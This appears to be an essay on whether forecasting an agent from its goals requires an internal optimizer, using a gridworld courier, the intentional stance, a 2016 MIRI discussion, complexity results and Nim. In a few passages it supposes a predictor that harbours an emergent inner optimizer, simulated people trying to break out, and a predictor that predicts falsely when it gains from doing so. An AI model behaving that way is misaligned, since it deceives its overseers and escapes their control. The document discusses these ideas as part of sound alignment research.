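# Whether predicting an agent from its goals requires running an internal optimizer

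## Predicting an agent from its goals

People mostly predict one another's behaviour from goals. If a neighbour wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at 8:10, we can predict that she will probably leave the house by eight without knowing anything about her brain. The method also works on animals and some machines. It requires a goal, a set of beliefs, and an assumption about how well the agent pursues the goal given those beliefs. The predictor, which is the system making the forecast, then works out what such an agent would do.

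Predicting an agent from its goals involves working out which action best serves them. This can take a lot of effort, because the agent has to solve the same problem. A predictor that solves it by comparing plans and keeping the best one contains a small optimizer. People who design AI systems to forecast without acting would like to know whether this kind of prediction requires one.

### The intentional stance

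In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. His example is a person playing chess against a computer who tries to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the electrical inputs through the hardware, which would work in principle but take far too long. She could take the design stance, assume that the program runs as written, and follow its instructions step by step, but Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict that way. Her best hope was to assume that the program was well designed for winning and look for the best move, given the rules, the position and the goal.

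Dennett acknowledged that such forecasts can fail in several ways. The predictor may ascribe the wrong goals or information to the machine, the position may have no single best move, or the predictor may be worse at chess than the machine. A weak player facing a strong program knows which goal to ascribe to it but still cannot forecast its move.

A decade later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) set out the method in steps. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want. From there, "a little practical reasoning" will often yield the action. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires. Even when the reasoning does not settle on one action, it narrows the options. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many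 legal moves have anything in their favor. The amount of reasoning needed depends on the case. It is easy to predict what a mouse will do when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, but to predict a chess move the predictor must be able to play chess.

A predictor can take the intentional stance without holding any view about what goes on inside the agent. For Dennett, the calculation is the same whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment in the same tradition, also treats the stance as optional and allows that a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Some of these interpretations don't help with prediction. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that wants above all to stay where it is. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could have predicted that without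 mentioning a desire.

### The formal model, on a small map

Suppose a courier walks on a grid of 400 cells, 20 wide and 20 high. Fixed walls block movement between some neighboring cells, but every cell can be reached and any cell can be her destination. She moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, takes a shortest route to her destination and stops there. The predictor has the map, her current cell and her destination, and must predict her next step.

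The standard way to write such a situation down is a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form, which has these parts:

- a set of states (for the courier, the 400 cells);
- a set of actions (the four steps);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action (here there is no chance involved, and the walls enter by ruling moves out);
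- a reward function R (here −1 for every step until she arrives);
- a discount rate γ, which shrinks rewards that come later (here 1, meaning no shrinkage, since every route she takes comes to an end);
- a distribution over starting states, which does no work in this example.

The reward function specifies the goal. The courier's beliefs are her map and the cell she thinks she is in, and the example assumes both are correct. The planning problem is to find the action or plan that best serves a given goal in a given environment, starting from the current state.

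The solution has a compact form in the optimal value function, Q*. For a state s and an action a, Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible ever after. It satisfies a recursive equation, the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and E averages over the chances of reaching it:

```
Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]
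```

For the courier this is simple. Q* is minus the number of steps on the shortest route that begins with the step in question.

What remains is the assumption about rationality, and two rules are in common use. One has the agent take the action with the highest Q*. The other, known as Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule, lets the agent make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

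```
P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / sum over a′ of exp(β Q*(s, a′))
```

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent gets closer to always choosing the best one. A goal-plus-rationality model consists of a goal, the beliefs ascribed to the agent, and a choice rule of this kind.

The diagram shows part of the courier's grid, six rows by four columns. C is the courier, D is her destination, and the bars are a wall between columns 7 and 8. Each remaining cell shows how many steps it is from D.

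```
           col 6   col 7   col 8   col 9
row 12       5       4       3       2
row 11       6       5   |   2       1
row 10       7       C   |   1       D
row  9       8       7   |   2       1
row  8       7       6   |   3       2
row  7       6       5       4       3
```

The courier is two columns from D but six steps away, because she has to go round the top of the wall. Q* at her cell is −6 for north and −8 for both south and west, and the wall rules out east. The best-action rule forecasts north. The softmax rule with β = 1 gives north about 79 percent and south and west a little under 11 percent each. With β = 2, north gets 96 percent.

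Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the softmax rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives its exponential form from axioms. The central axiom is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. The courier's odds of going north over south would then stay the same if someone walled off the west. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must also equal the odds of a over c. So the function that turns value differences into odds must turn sums into products, and if better actions are always more likely, only an exponential does that. Pitis's values differ slightly from Q* because they include a bonus for having options open, but they obey a similar recursion.

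Neither rule fully describes human behavior. Skalse and Abate stress that the real relation between what people prefer and what they do is far more complex than any of the standard rules. For the courier, a more important gap is that both rules take Q* as given. One picks the largest of at most four Q* values and the other exponentiates them, but neither computes them. The Bellman equation determines Q* uniquely, but someone or something still has to solve it. A goal-plus-rationality model can therefore describe the courier completely and still yield no forecast until Q* is supplied.

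The demand grows when the predictor has to guess the goal as well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned Dennett's stance into a computation of this kind, with a softmax rule over planned routes. Their model first uses the steps seen so far to weigh the possible goals, then averages the forecasts:

```
P(next step | past steps) = sum over goals g of P(next step | g) · P(g | past steps)
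```

Each goal in the sum needs its own set of values, so a predictor that was not given the courier's destination might need up to 400 sets.

People seem to make inferences much like these. In one of the experiments by Baker and colleagues, 16 participants watched animated figures cross a 17 by 9 grid with a wall in it and rated which of three marked goals each figure was heading for. In one condition, the wall had a gap, but the figure walked around the wall anyway. Participants gave less weight to a goal that the figure could have reached by a shorter route through the gap, and so did the model. The inference requires some grasp of which route would have been efficient, but the result doesn't show how the observer gets it.

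### Models with no goal in them

A predictor can also be a heuristic policy model, which maps situations directly to likely actions without treating anything as a goal or searching at prediction time. Its input can still include the courier's destination along with the courier's position.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make nearly the same division. They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, and they use Bayes' rule to infer from behavior alone how probable each description is. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) gives a practical reason for wanting direct models: people often seem to follow a script. It also describes the usual trade-off. Models that copy behavior need a lot of data and generalize poorly, while models that infer goals need a lot of computation at prediction time.

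Three predictors of the courier will serve for comparison:

- The path searcher generates routes from her current cell to the destination, measures them, keeps the shortest and forecasts its first step.
- The lookup table holds a ready answer for every pair of current cell and destination. That makes 160,000 entries, counting the 400 in which she has already arrived.
- The compass rule is "move toward the destination". It closes the larger of the two gaps, east–west or north–south, and closes the north–south gap if they are equal. It ignores walls.

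Shortest routes often tie, so suppose the courier breaks ties by taking the step the compass rule predicts. If that step is not among the tied options, the courier takes the first one available in the order north, east, south, west. The path searcher and the table break ties the same way. The compass rule is then never wrong on open ground, and it takes almost no computation.

The rule is wrong at C. The destination, D, is two columns east in the same row, so the rule predicts a step east, but a wall blocks that move and the courier goes north. An obvious repair is to skip blocked moves and close whichever gap is left, but at C there is no other gap, so the repaired rule makes no prediction. One cell further north, in row 11, D is one row to the south, so the repaired rule predicts that she will return to C, but she continues north to row 12.

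The right step at C depends on where the wall ends, which the neighboring cells don't show. If the wall ran two rows further north, the route around the top would take ten steps and the route around the bottom eight, so the correct forecast would switch to south even though the cells next to the courier were the same.

### Search and internal optimizers

The path searcher and the lookup table make identical forecasts from every cell of this grid. They differ in how they produce those forecasts internally, and describing that difference requires a definition based on mechanism.

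Search means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them against an objective, and keeping the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms qualify, and so do the algorithms that train neural networks. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because it runs no procedure and the person who designed it did the searching.

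Hubinger and colleagues apply the word "optimizer" to a whole trained network. Here, an internal optimizer is any part of a system that carries out such a search, and an embedded search is one that a predictor runs to work out what another agent will do. The path searcher runs an embedded search with route length as its objective. The lookup table and the compass rule do not, however the table was filled in.

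Dennett's stance instead classifies a thing by how well goals predict its behavior. Evan Hubinger explained the preference for a definition based on mechanism in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A model that searches and a model that relies on heuristics can behave identically throughout training but differently in new situations, so their behavior in training is not enough to distinguish them. A footnote in the 2019 paper covers a weakness in the definition, which is that it is unclear whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent objective, or whether search is enough.

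These two ideas let us separate how the courier chooses her routes from how the predictor forecasts them. As long as her routes are short, we can predict her equally well from the intentional stance whether she plans each trip afresh or walks by habit. However she chooses, the predictor may or may not run a search. The question is whether a predictor that forecasts an agent from its goals has to run an internal optimizer, or whether another method can give the same answers with an amount of computation that a real system could manage.

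A non-agentic predictor is meant to forecast what agents will do without choosing its own outputs to reach a goal. One example is the Scientist AI that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. If accurate forecasting required searching for plans that serve a goal, training the system to be accurate would also tend to build an optimizer into it. One objection the paper sets out to answer is that an inner optimizer could emerge in such a system.

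## The argument that predicting a planner requires planning

The path searcher predicts the courier by planning her route for her. There is an argument that any good predictor of a capable agent has to do much the same:

1. An agent's actions are the ones that serve its goal, given its beliefs.
2. Simulating whatever produces those actions, such as a brain, takes far too much computation.
3. So the predictor must derive the actions from the goal.
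4. Deriving them means solving the agent's planning problem.
5. Solving a planning problem takes a search.
6. So the predictor contains a search.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions and the other four are premises.

Step 4 extends Dennett's point about chess to planning in general. Suppose someone who never makes mistakes is solving a hard sudoku. We can predict confidently that she will fill in the grid correctly, but to predict which digit she will write in the top left cell, we have to solve the puzzle ourselves or get the answer from someone else.

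### The 2016 discussion

An early version of the argument comes from a 2016 online discussion. Jessica Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit looking for a mathematical theory of good reasoning that AI designers could rely on. She posted "Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems", which summarized a conversation with Nate Soares, who ran the institute. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey commented on the post. *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies* collects Dewey's comments and the replies from Taylor and Christiano. None of them wrote the argument out in six steps, and they disagreed about how much of it to accept.

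Taylor and Soares had been discussing how to tell an AI system what to do. One option is to give it a goal in the world. Another is to build what Christiano calls an act-based system, which chooses each action by predicting something about its user, such as what the user would do or approve of. Taylor saw an advantage in relying on short-term predictions, because designers can check them against what happens. They have no similar test for whether a system has the right concept of what it is supposed to pursue.

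Soares agreed about the advantage but argued that a system that can predict a human in a room must be using some kind of "consequentialist" machinery, meaning machinery that chooses options for their expected consequences. The system might, for example, model the human as a roughly rational agent. He inferred that designers would probably have to understand consequentialist reasoning before they could build such a predictor. He also worried that if the predictor simulated people in enough detail, the simulated people might try to break out of the system.

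Dewey did not see why the designers would need that understanding. He wrote that people expect to build predictors that work on many kinds of systems without first understanding each kind, and he asked why consequentialists should be different.

Taylor replied with a paraphrase of Soares's argument. If a system predicts a human making plans, its designers need to explain why it succeeds. It might learn a physical model of the human and run it, as could happen in principle with Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But this would take more computation than a real predictor could do. More plausibly, the system works out the human's goal and predicts the plan by using its own ability to plan for that goal. To be confident in such a system, designers would have to know how its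 planning works. The study of correct planning has unsolved problems, including some in decision theory, and the system would have to get some of the same questions right. Taylor added that she was not sure what to think of this argument.

This paraphrase contains most of steps 1 to 4. But its conclusion is about what the designers must know, and it leaves open how the system's "planning capabilities" produce a plan.

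Taylor had also asked Soares about computer vision, where trained networks succeed although nobody can write down how to recognize a cat. She gave several reasons to think vision is easier. It does not require a series of thoughts, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, and humans do it with something like a neural network. Misidentifying an object is also much less dangerous than planning toward the wrong goal.

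Dewey thought there was a less demanding option than either simulation or built-in planning. He suggested that a model far simpler than his whole brain, such as a rough cognitive model or a trained neural network, could approximately predict most of his behavior. He expected that an AI system would not need hand-made planning faculties to learn to predict planners, "any more than it'll need weather faculties to predict weather". The comparison with vision even seemed to him to support his view, since humans plan with neural networks.

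The weather comparison is a good reply to Soares's claim about designers, because a network can learn to forecast rain from past data without anyone programming meteorology into it. But a network that forecasts rain well has presumably learned something about how weather behaves, and one that forecasts planners well may likewise have learned to plan. Dewey was discussing what designers have to build in, which leaves open what the network will learn in training.

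### Christiano's reconstruction

Christiano approached the argument differently, reconstructing the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as he understood it. On this view, humans rely on something vaguely consequentialist whenever they reason about hard problems, because they have to decide which strategy to try, what to focus on and what to ignore. Some tasks don't need this ability, and designers can train a predictor for them directly. Christiano mentions one suggested cutoff, anything a human can do in a tenth of a second, but the actual boundary is unclear. An intelligent agent, however, can work on any hard problem, so predicting its behavior is in a sense a "universal" example of a task that needs consequentialism.

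On this view, an AI design that "just" requires a good predictor may not make the problem any simpler. If the predictor only has to handle an easy domain, the designers could work on that domain directly. If it has to predict intelligent agents, it will probably need some kind of consequentialism, with all the dangers that brings. Leaving consequentialism out of the design makes things worse, because it will probably arise inside the trained model anyway, in a form nobody understands.

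Christiano thought this was mostly right. He hoped people could train a simple model to control other computing machinery, and he expected the result to be consequentialist in the sense that its behavior is optimized to achieve some consequence. He did not expect anyone to train a simple model that directly solves every problem a human can solve.

That sense is weak enough to include the courier's lookup table, which runs no search. Christiano's agreement therefore doesn't commit him to step 6.

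Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how researchers should respond. Yudkowsky, as Christiano described him, pictured an agent that reasons correctly in the long run because its designers gave it the right decision theory at the start. Christiano thought an agent might start with a wrong theory and still come to reason correctly, because it defers to humans who can correct it. He also thought researchers should first try to align systems built with existing techniques, whether or not new techniques came later. In his view, Yudkowsky had not seriously engaged with the possibility of using reinforcement learning to train agents how to think.

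Dewey later accepted that something "somewhat consequentialist" happens in all kinds of complex computation, but asked why that would call for better decision theory. Christiano listed three possible reasons and found the first two unpersuasive. The first was that an agent with the wrong decision theory may see no reason to change it, so designers might want to choose correctly the first time. The second was that there may be surprising failures that only a better theory would reveal. The third was that designers who want to understand their agents need to know how effective decision-making works, because otherwise the algorithms they understand will tend to lose out to ones they don't.

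### Predicting a minute of thought and two weeks of it

Taylor answered the weather comparison by looking at how people think through a hard problem. Part of solving it is deciding what to think about next. In her simplified picture, a person glances at a question, recognizes what kind it is and picks a strategy. The person follows that strategy for a while, then looks at the result and picks the next thought in the same way. Each choice may be quick and shallow, but a long chain of them can solve a difficult problem.

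Suppose a system has to predict Taylor's answer to a complicated mathematical question. She will presumably get it right, so the system needs the right answer, and it may have to break the question into parts as she would. If it chooses the parts badly, it will do a lot of work that doesn't help it predict her answer, and it would need a huge amount of hardware to compensate.

Suppose each stage of a problem offers ten ways to continue, and only one is useful. A problem with three stages has 1,000 possible paths, and a computer can try them all. A problem with twenty stages has 10^20, too many to try, so the predictor needs some way to tell which continuations are promising, and that ability is a large part of what makes a person good at the problem.

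Taylor thought it was clear that predicting a human who thinks for two weeks requires planning, but less clear for one who thinks for a minute. Shallow pattern recognition might sometimes be enough to predict a minute's thought, but she did not expect it to work for someone doing new research over more than an hour. She argued that once a system can work out which thoughts to think in order to predict a person well, its planning looks at least as competent as the person's, even if its intermediate steps are quite different.

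She doubted that ordinary neural networks could choose their own thoughts in this way, but thought that neural Turing machines, which couple a network to a memory it can read and write, might be able to. Her doubt about ordinary networks is now outdated. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering choose what to work on next as they go, which is the kind of extended thinking she had in mind.

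The argument also applies to predictors of things that don't plan. Taylor gave the example of a weather forecaster that decides to simulate the clouds over one important region in detail. She thought primitive planning would be enough for this. Designers could train a network to choose which simulations to run and reward it for how much each one improved the forecast.

Dewey objected that this was a different argument from the one they had started with, which was that predicting planners requires the ability to plan because the predictor has to emulate the planner. Taylor was now arguing that predicting anything difficult requires some prioritizing. The two kinds of planning have different objectives. A predictor plans the courier's route to find a short one, but it decides which clouds to simulate to get an accurate forecast with a reasonable amount of computation. Forecasting two weeks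 of someone's research could well involve both.

### A good plan for the wrong goal

Taylor worried about predictors that are very good at finding plans that serve a given objective but only fair at working out which objective a person has. Such a predictor's forecasts may be right throughout training, but in a new situation it may output a competent plan for something the person never wanted.

The courier example shows how this could go unnoticed. If the delivery address and the nearest café were in the same grid cell on every training trip, a predictor could treat the café as her goal and still forecast all of those trips correctly. If the address were in row 2 and the café in row 15 on a later trip, the predictor would output a shortest route to the café, even though the courier was going to the address.

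This prediction is wrong, and the error could do more harm in an act-based system, which may carry out whatever it predicts its user would do. A system that plans well will get to the café, whereas one that plans badly would probably produce a muddle. Taylor liked short-term predictions because designers can test them, but the designers' tests here could not distinguish the two goals.

Dewey asked whether a safe predictor differed from an accurate one. Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor will be safe, but one that is only somewhat accurate might not be. She suspected that some systems would make accurate, safe predictions with an enormous amount of computing power, but partly accurate, dangerous ones with a realistic amount. Her most extreme example was a predictor that pursues its own goal and predicts correctly except when it would gain from being wrong. That example raises the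 separate question of whether a planning predictor is itself an agent. Her main case doesn't require it to be one, because a predictor with no goals of its own can still ascribe the wrong goal to someone else.

It doesn't require a search either. A lookup table with perfect routes to every café would make the same mistake.

### Three claims that need separating

The participants moved between claims about designers and claims about predictors, and the word "planning" covered both finding an answer and having one. The argument in the numbered list needs the last of these three claims:

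- The designer must understand planning in order to build the predictor.
- The predictor must solve planning problems.
- The predictor must run a search.

The claim about designers weakened during the discussion, when Taylor came to agree that a neural Turing machine could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding how, because planning made its predictions better. She said the more controversial claim was that designers must understand planning to train *safe* predictors of humans. Christiano's reconstruction also suggests that designers can get a predictor to work without understanding planning, since it includes a warning about consequentialism appearing in a trained model without the designers' understanding.

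Taylor offered one case in which a lack of theory might also hurt accuracy. If the human is writing a paper on decision theory, a predictor that plans with the wrong decision theory may get the paper wrong, and the right theory must be among the hypotheses it can consider. She was trying to give the strongest version of the argument and was not fully convinced by it. A commenter replied that for any model with a bad decision theory, there should be a closely related model with a better one that makes better predictions. Training would favor the better model once some of the data distinguished the two.

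Dewey returned to the designers' side of the question in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), written while he was leading technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying, but he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic theory of this kind had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. He estimated around a 20 percent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and around 10 percent given the alternatives. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that humans approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that humans endorse. If this worked, designers could supervise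 a system's planning without a full theory of it.

The claim that the predictor must solve planning problems has better support. The sudoku example supports it for forecasts of exact actions, and Taylor's argument supports it for long stretches of thought. Dewey's reply that a rough model can predict most of what he does is also plausible, because most of what people do takes little difficult planning. The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of a person's behavior, and a predictor may need to plan only to predict some of those parts.

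Nobody in the discussion argued separately that the predictor must run a search. Christiano used "brute force search" to mean the training process that finds the predictor, which happens before the predictor makes any forecast. Taylor came closest with her long chains of thought, but she described each choice in the chain as shallow pattern recognition. A system could follow such a chain without generating several plans and scoring them.

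A later forum post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues for a similar conclusion on different grounds. A commenter objected that its examples start with a boxed, advanced consequentialist whose job is to predict accurately, whereas people normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The reply was that the best-fitting model is itself likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that heuristic systems are not. This reasoning depends on how general the predictor has to be, not on how much computation it takes to simulate brains, and it makes a consequentialist model likely rather than necessary.

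### Which premises are open to challenge

If step 2 means simulating a brain in physical detail, it is the hardest premise to dispute. But step 3 does not follow from it unless the only two ways to predict an agent are to simulate it and to derive its actions from its goal. Dewey in effect proposed a third way, which is to learn the pattern of the agent's behavior from examples. How far that can go, and what resources it would require, is an open question at this point in the argument.

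Step 1 is an idealization. A model that allows for habits and mistakes may need less compute than one that assumes full rationality. It could also need more, if it has to first work out the best plan and then predict how the person will depart from it.

Step 4 depends on how detailed the forecast has to be. Someone with no skill at chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, but not which moves they will play. A predictor that only has to forecast outcomes like this can skip most of the agent's planning problem.

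Step 5 introduces the internal optimizer, and the 2016 discussion supported this premise less than any other. The courier's lookup table is an exception to it on a small map. Whether anything similar is possible for agents in larger worlds depends on what it takes to solve a planning problem when the answers do not fit in a table.

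## Solving a planning problem without searching

The courier's lookup table gives the right plan without comparing plans, but on harder problems comparing plans might be the only way to find the right one. That depends on how hard planning problems can get, and on whether a problem's difficulty determines which methods can solve it.

### Using a predictor as a planner

Suppose a predictor forecasts the next action of an agent that always plans perfectly, and suppose its forecasts are right for every environment, goal and state. Its owner can then use it to make plans of her own:

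```
while the goal has not been reached:
    action = forecast(environment, goal, state)
    state  = result of taking that action
```

A predictor can be used to plan even when there is no real agent to predict. To find the shortest route from C to D, someone can describe an imaginary courier at C who is heading for D, take the step that the predictor forecasts, and ask again from the next cell. She reaches D after six forecasts. Whatever the predictor does internally, the predictor and the loop together are a planner, and the loop does almost none of the computation. So forecasting a perfect planner step by step can't be much easier than planning.

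A single forecast can settle a hard question. Suppose it is White's move in a chess game where a win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and an arbiter offers White ¾ of a point to stop. If White can force a win, a perfect player declines. If she can't, she accepts, because the most she can get against a perfect opponent is ½. Anyone who can forecast her answer therefore knows whether White has a forced win. Some noise in her choices doesn't make the forecast easier, because a player who follows the softmax rule accepts more than half the time in exactly the same positions.

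Predicting an agent accurately therefore solves its planning problem, provided that the predictor is right in every case, including the hardest, and the agent knows exactly what its options are worth. Real predictors and agents rarely meet either condition.

### How hard planning can be

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. NP is the class of problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and any amount of time. EXPTIME allows exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

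Planning is in P when the description lists every state, as the courier's map lists its 400 cells. Dynamic programming, for example, marks the destination 0, its open neighbors 1, their unmarked neighbors 2, and so on until every cell has its distance. The best step from any cell is to the neighbor with the lowest number. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in a listed Markov decision process is P-complete, so running many processors in parallel most likely can't speed it up greatly. Parallel processors do help a lot when each action has only one possible outcome, as the courier's do. When the agent can't fully observe what state it is in, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

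Most planning problems are described without listing every state. A machine with 40 switches has about a trillion states, but a page is enough to describe it. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied compact descriptions in which a state is a set of facts and each operator has preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it and postconditions that hold afterwards. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

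The proof that PSPACE is enough uses a search that needs very little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as the halfway point and runs the same check on each half. It holds at most about log N states in memory at once, but it may take an enormous amount of time.

N can be exponentially large, because some goals have no short plan. The next step can still be easy to predict. Moving a tower of 64 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about 1.8 × 10^19 moves, but the first move is simple to work out, because the smallest disk goes to the spare peg whenever the number of disks is even. If P and PSPACE are different, Bylander's theorem rules out only a fast method that works for every description.

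Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that planning problems range from highly parallelizable ones to ones that need exponential space, depending on how the decision process is described and what kind of policy is allowed.

An opponent can make planning even harder. *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) shows that deciding whether White has a forced win is EXPTIME-complete for chess on boards of any size. The result assumes chess without the rule that ends a game after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. It is stronger than a PSPACE-completeness result, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems in EXPTIME are outside P. So no polynomial-time program can play perfect chess on all board sizes,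 and by the arbiter's offer, none can predict a perfect player either.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changed

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the fall of 2026. These results don't affect theorems that a problem is complete for its class, or the proof that P and EXPTIME differ, but the assumptions people use to interpret those theorems are less secure.

One of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. If so, some NP-hard planning problems may be solvable faster in the worst case than researchers had assumed, though this doesn't put them in P.

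*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that P ≠ NP was still unproved at the end of November 2026. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 percent when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. None of these results separates P from PSPACE, so the difficulty of Bylander's planning problem, unlike that of generalized chess, is widely believed but still unproved.

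### Why a cost does not imply a method

A problem's complexity class applies to every program that solves it, however the program works. Bylander points out that his worst-case results hold whether a planner is deliberative, reactive or case-based (adapting old plans to new problems). The results therefore can't show which kind of planner a program is. For example, a proof that perfect chess takes exponential time doesn't show what a program does during that time.

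A method can use little computation and still search. Dynamic programming never lists the courier's routes, but at the end it compares up to four neighboring cells and keeps the one with the lowest number. Under the definition of search as generating options, scoring them and keeping the best, this comparison is a search, though it takes very little computation.

The hardness results also apply less to real agents than to ideal ones. Bylander's paper begins with the observation that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. A grandmaster chooses a move in minutes, with far less computation than perfect play on a huge board would require. A predictor that must match her moves, including her mistakes, doesn't need to solve the problem of perfect play.

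Predicting a very good planner may therefore take a lot of work, but the predictor may not have to do that work when it makes the prediction. A mathematician may already have found a rule that gives the answer, or a computer may have worked out the answers beforehand. The agent being predicted may also have been observed solving the problem many times already.

### A rule that gives the move directly

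In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 objects, and we want to predict a perfect player's move.

The rule uses the exclusive-or of the pile sizes. Write the sizes in binary and put a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s:

```
3 = 0 1 1
4 = 1 0 0
5 = 1 0 1
    -----
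    0 1 0  = 2
```

As the mathematics website Cut the Knot explains, a winning move leaves piles whose exclusive-or is 0. Here the player has to flip the middle binary digit of one pile and change nothing else. Flipping it in the pile of 3 (binary 011) reduces that pile to 1 (binary 001). Flipping it in the pile of 4 or 5 would give 6 or 7, and players can't add objects. Reducing the 3 to 1 is therefore the only winning move, so we can predict that a perfect player will make it.

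Brilliant, an educational website, gives C. Bouton's proof. If the exclusive-or of the pile sizes is 0, any move makes it nonzero, because a move changes exactly one pile. If it is nonzero, some move brings it back to 0. A player who leaves 0 every time will eventually leave three empty piles, and so takes the last object.

Minimax search finds the same move by trying every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. From piles of 3, 4 and 5, there are 12 first moves and 431,128 complete games. A program that stores its result for each position needs to evaluate only 120 positions. The exclusive-or rule computes the move from the current pile sizes, without evaluating any later position.

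As the game gets larger, the number of positions grows much faster than the work needed to apply the rule. With 100 piles of up to 1,000 objects each, there are about 10^300 positions, far more than in ordinary chess, but the rule still takes only 99 exclusive-ors and a quick check of the piles. Nim can have more possible moves than chess and still be easy, and Fraenkel used this to refute the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves.

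A predictor that uses the rule is still predicting from a goal, but it derives the move without comparing options.

A rule like this is specific to the goal and environment it was made for. If the player who takes the last object loses instead, the exclusive-or rule works until a move would leave no pile larger than 1. The winning move is then to leave an odd number of piles of 1, rather than the even number that wins the original game. A minimax program can play the new game once someone reverses who wins at the end, but the rule has to be revised with a new piece of mathematics.

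How hard an agent is to predict can depend greatly on its exact goal. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. Bylander describes a simple way to solve a slightly modified version: unstack every block, then build the required stacks from the table up. An agent that does this is easy to predict because the method doesn't involve comparing plans. But finding the plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard, so an agent that always uses the fewest moves can be hard to predict, even if it wants the same stacks.

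For most planning problems, nobody knows a rule like the one for Nim. For generalized chess, no fast rule exists, because perfect play has been proven to take more than polynomial time by any method, whether a formula or a search.

### Doing the work in advance

The courier's lookup table works for any map small enough to write down. A computer fills the table by running the dynamic program once for each of the 400 possible destinations. A predictor that reruns the program for every forecast has done as much computation after 400 forecasts, and every later forecast takes it more computation than looking up the answer in the table.

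Beren Millidge, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, describes the general distinction. A direct optimizer works out the best response when a situation arises. An amortized optimizer learns a function from examples of situations and good responses, and afterwards just evaluates that function. The name comes from spreading the initial cost over many later uses. In notation close to what a commenter on the post proposed, where x is the situation and y a response:

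```
direct:     y = the response with the lowest cost(x, y), found when x arises
amortized:  y = f(x; φ), with φ chosen in advance to make f match
            good responses across many examples
```

Another commenter gave an example from language models. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. She can have the language model write many answers, rate them all and keep the best, which is a search. Or she can train the language model on the ratings until its first answer tends to be good. She uses the same reward model in both cases, but in the second the optimization happens during training.

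Many systems combine learning with search. Millidge cites AlphaGo, which plays Go, and EfficientZero, which learns to play video games. In these systems, one learned function proposes promising moves and another estimates how good a position is without playing it out, so the search has far fewer possibilities to examine. Designers can therefore adjust how much a system searches at prediction time, and more learning can replace some of that search.

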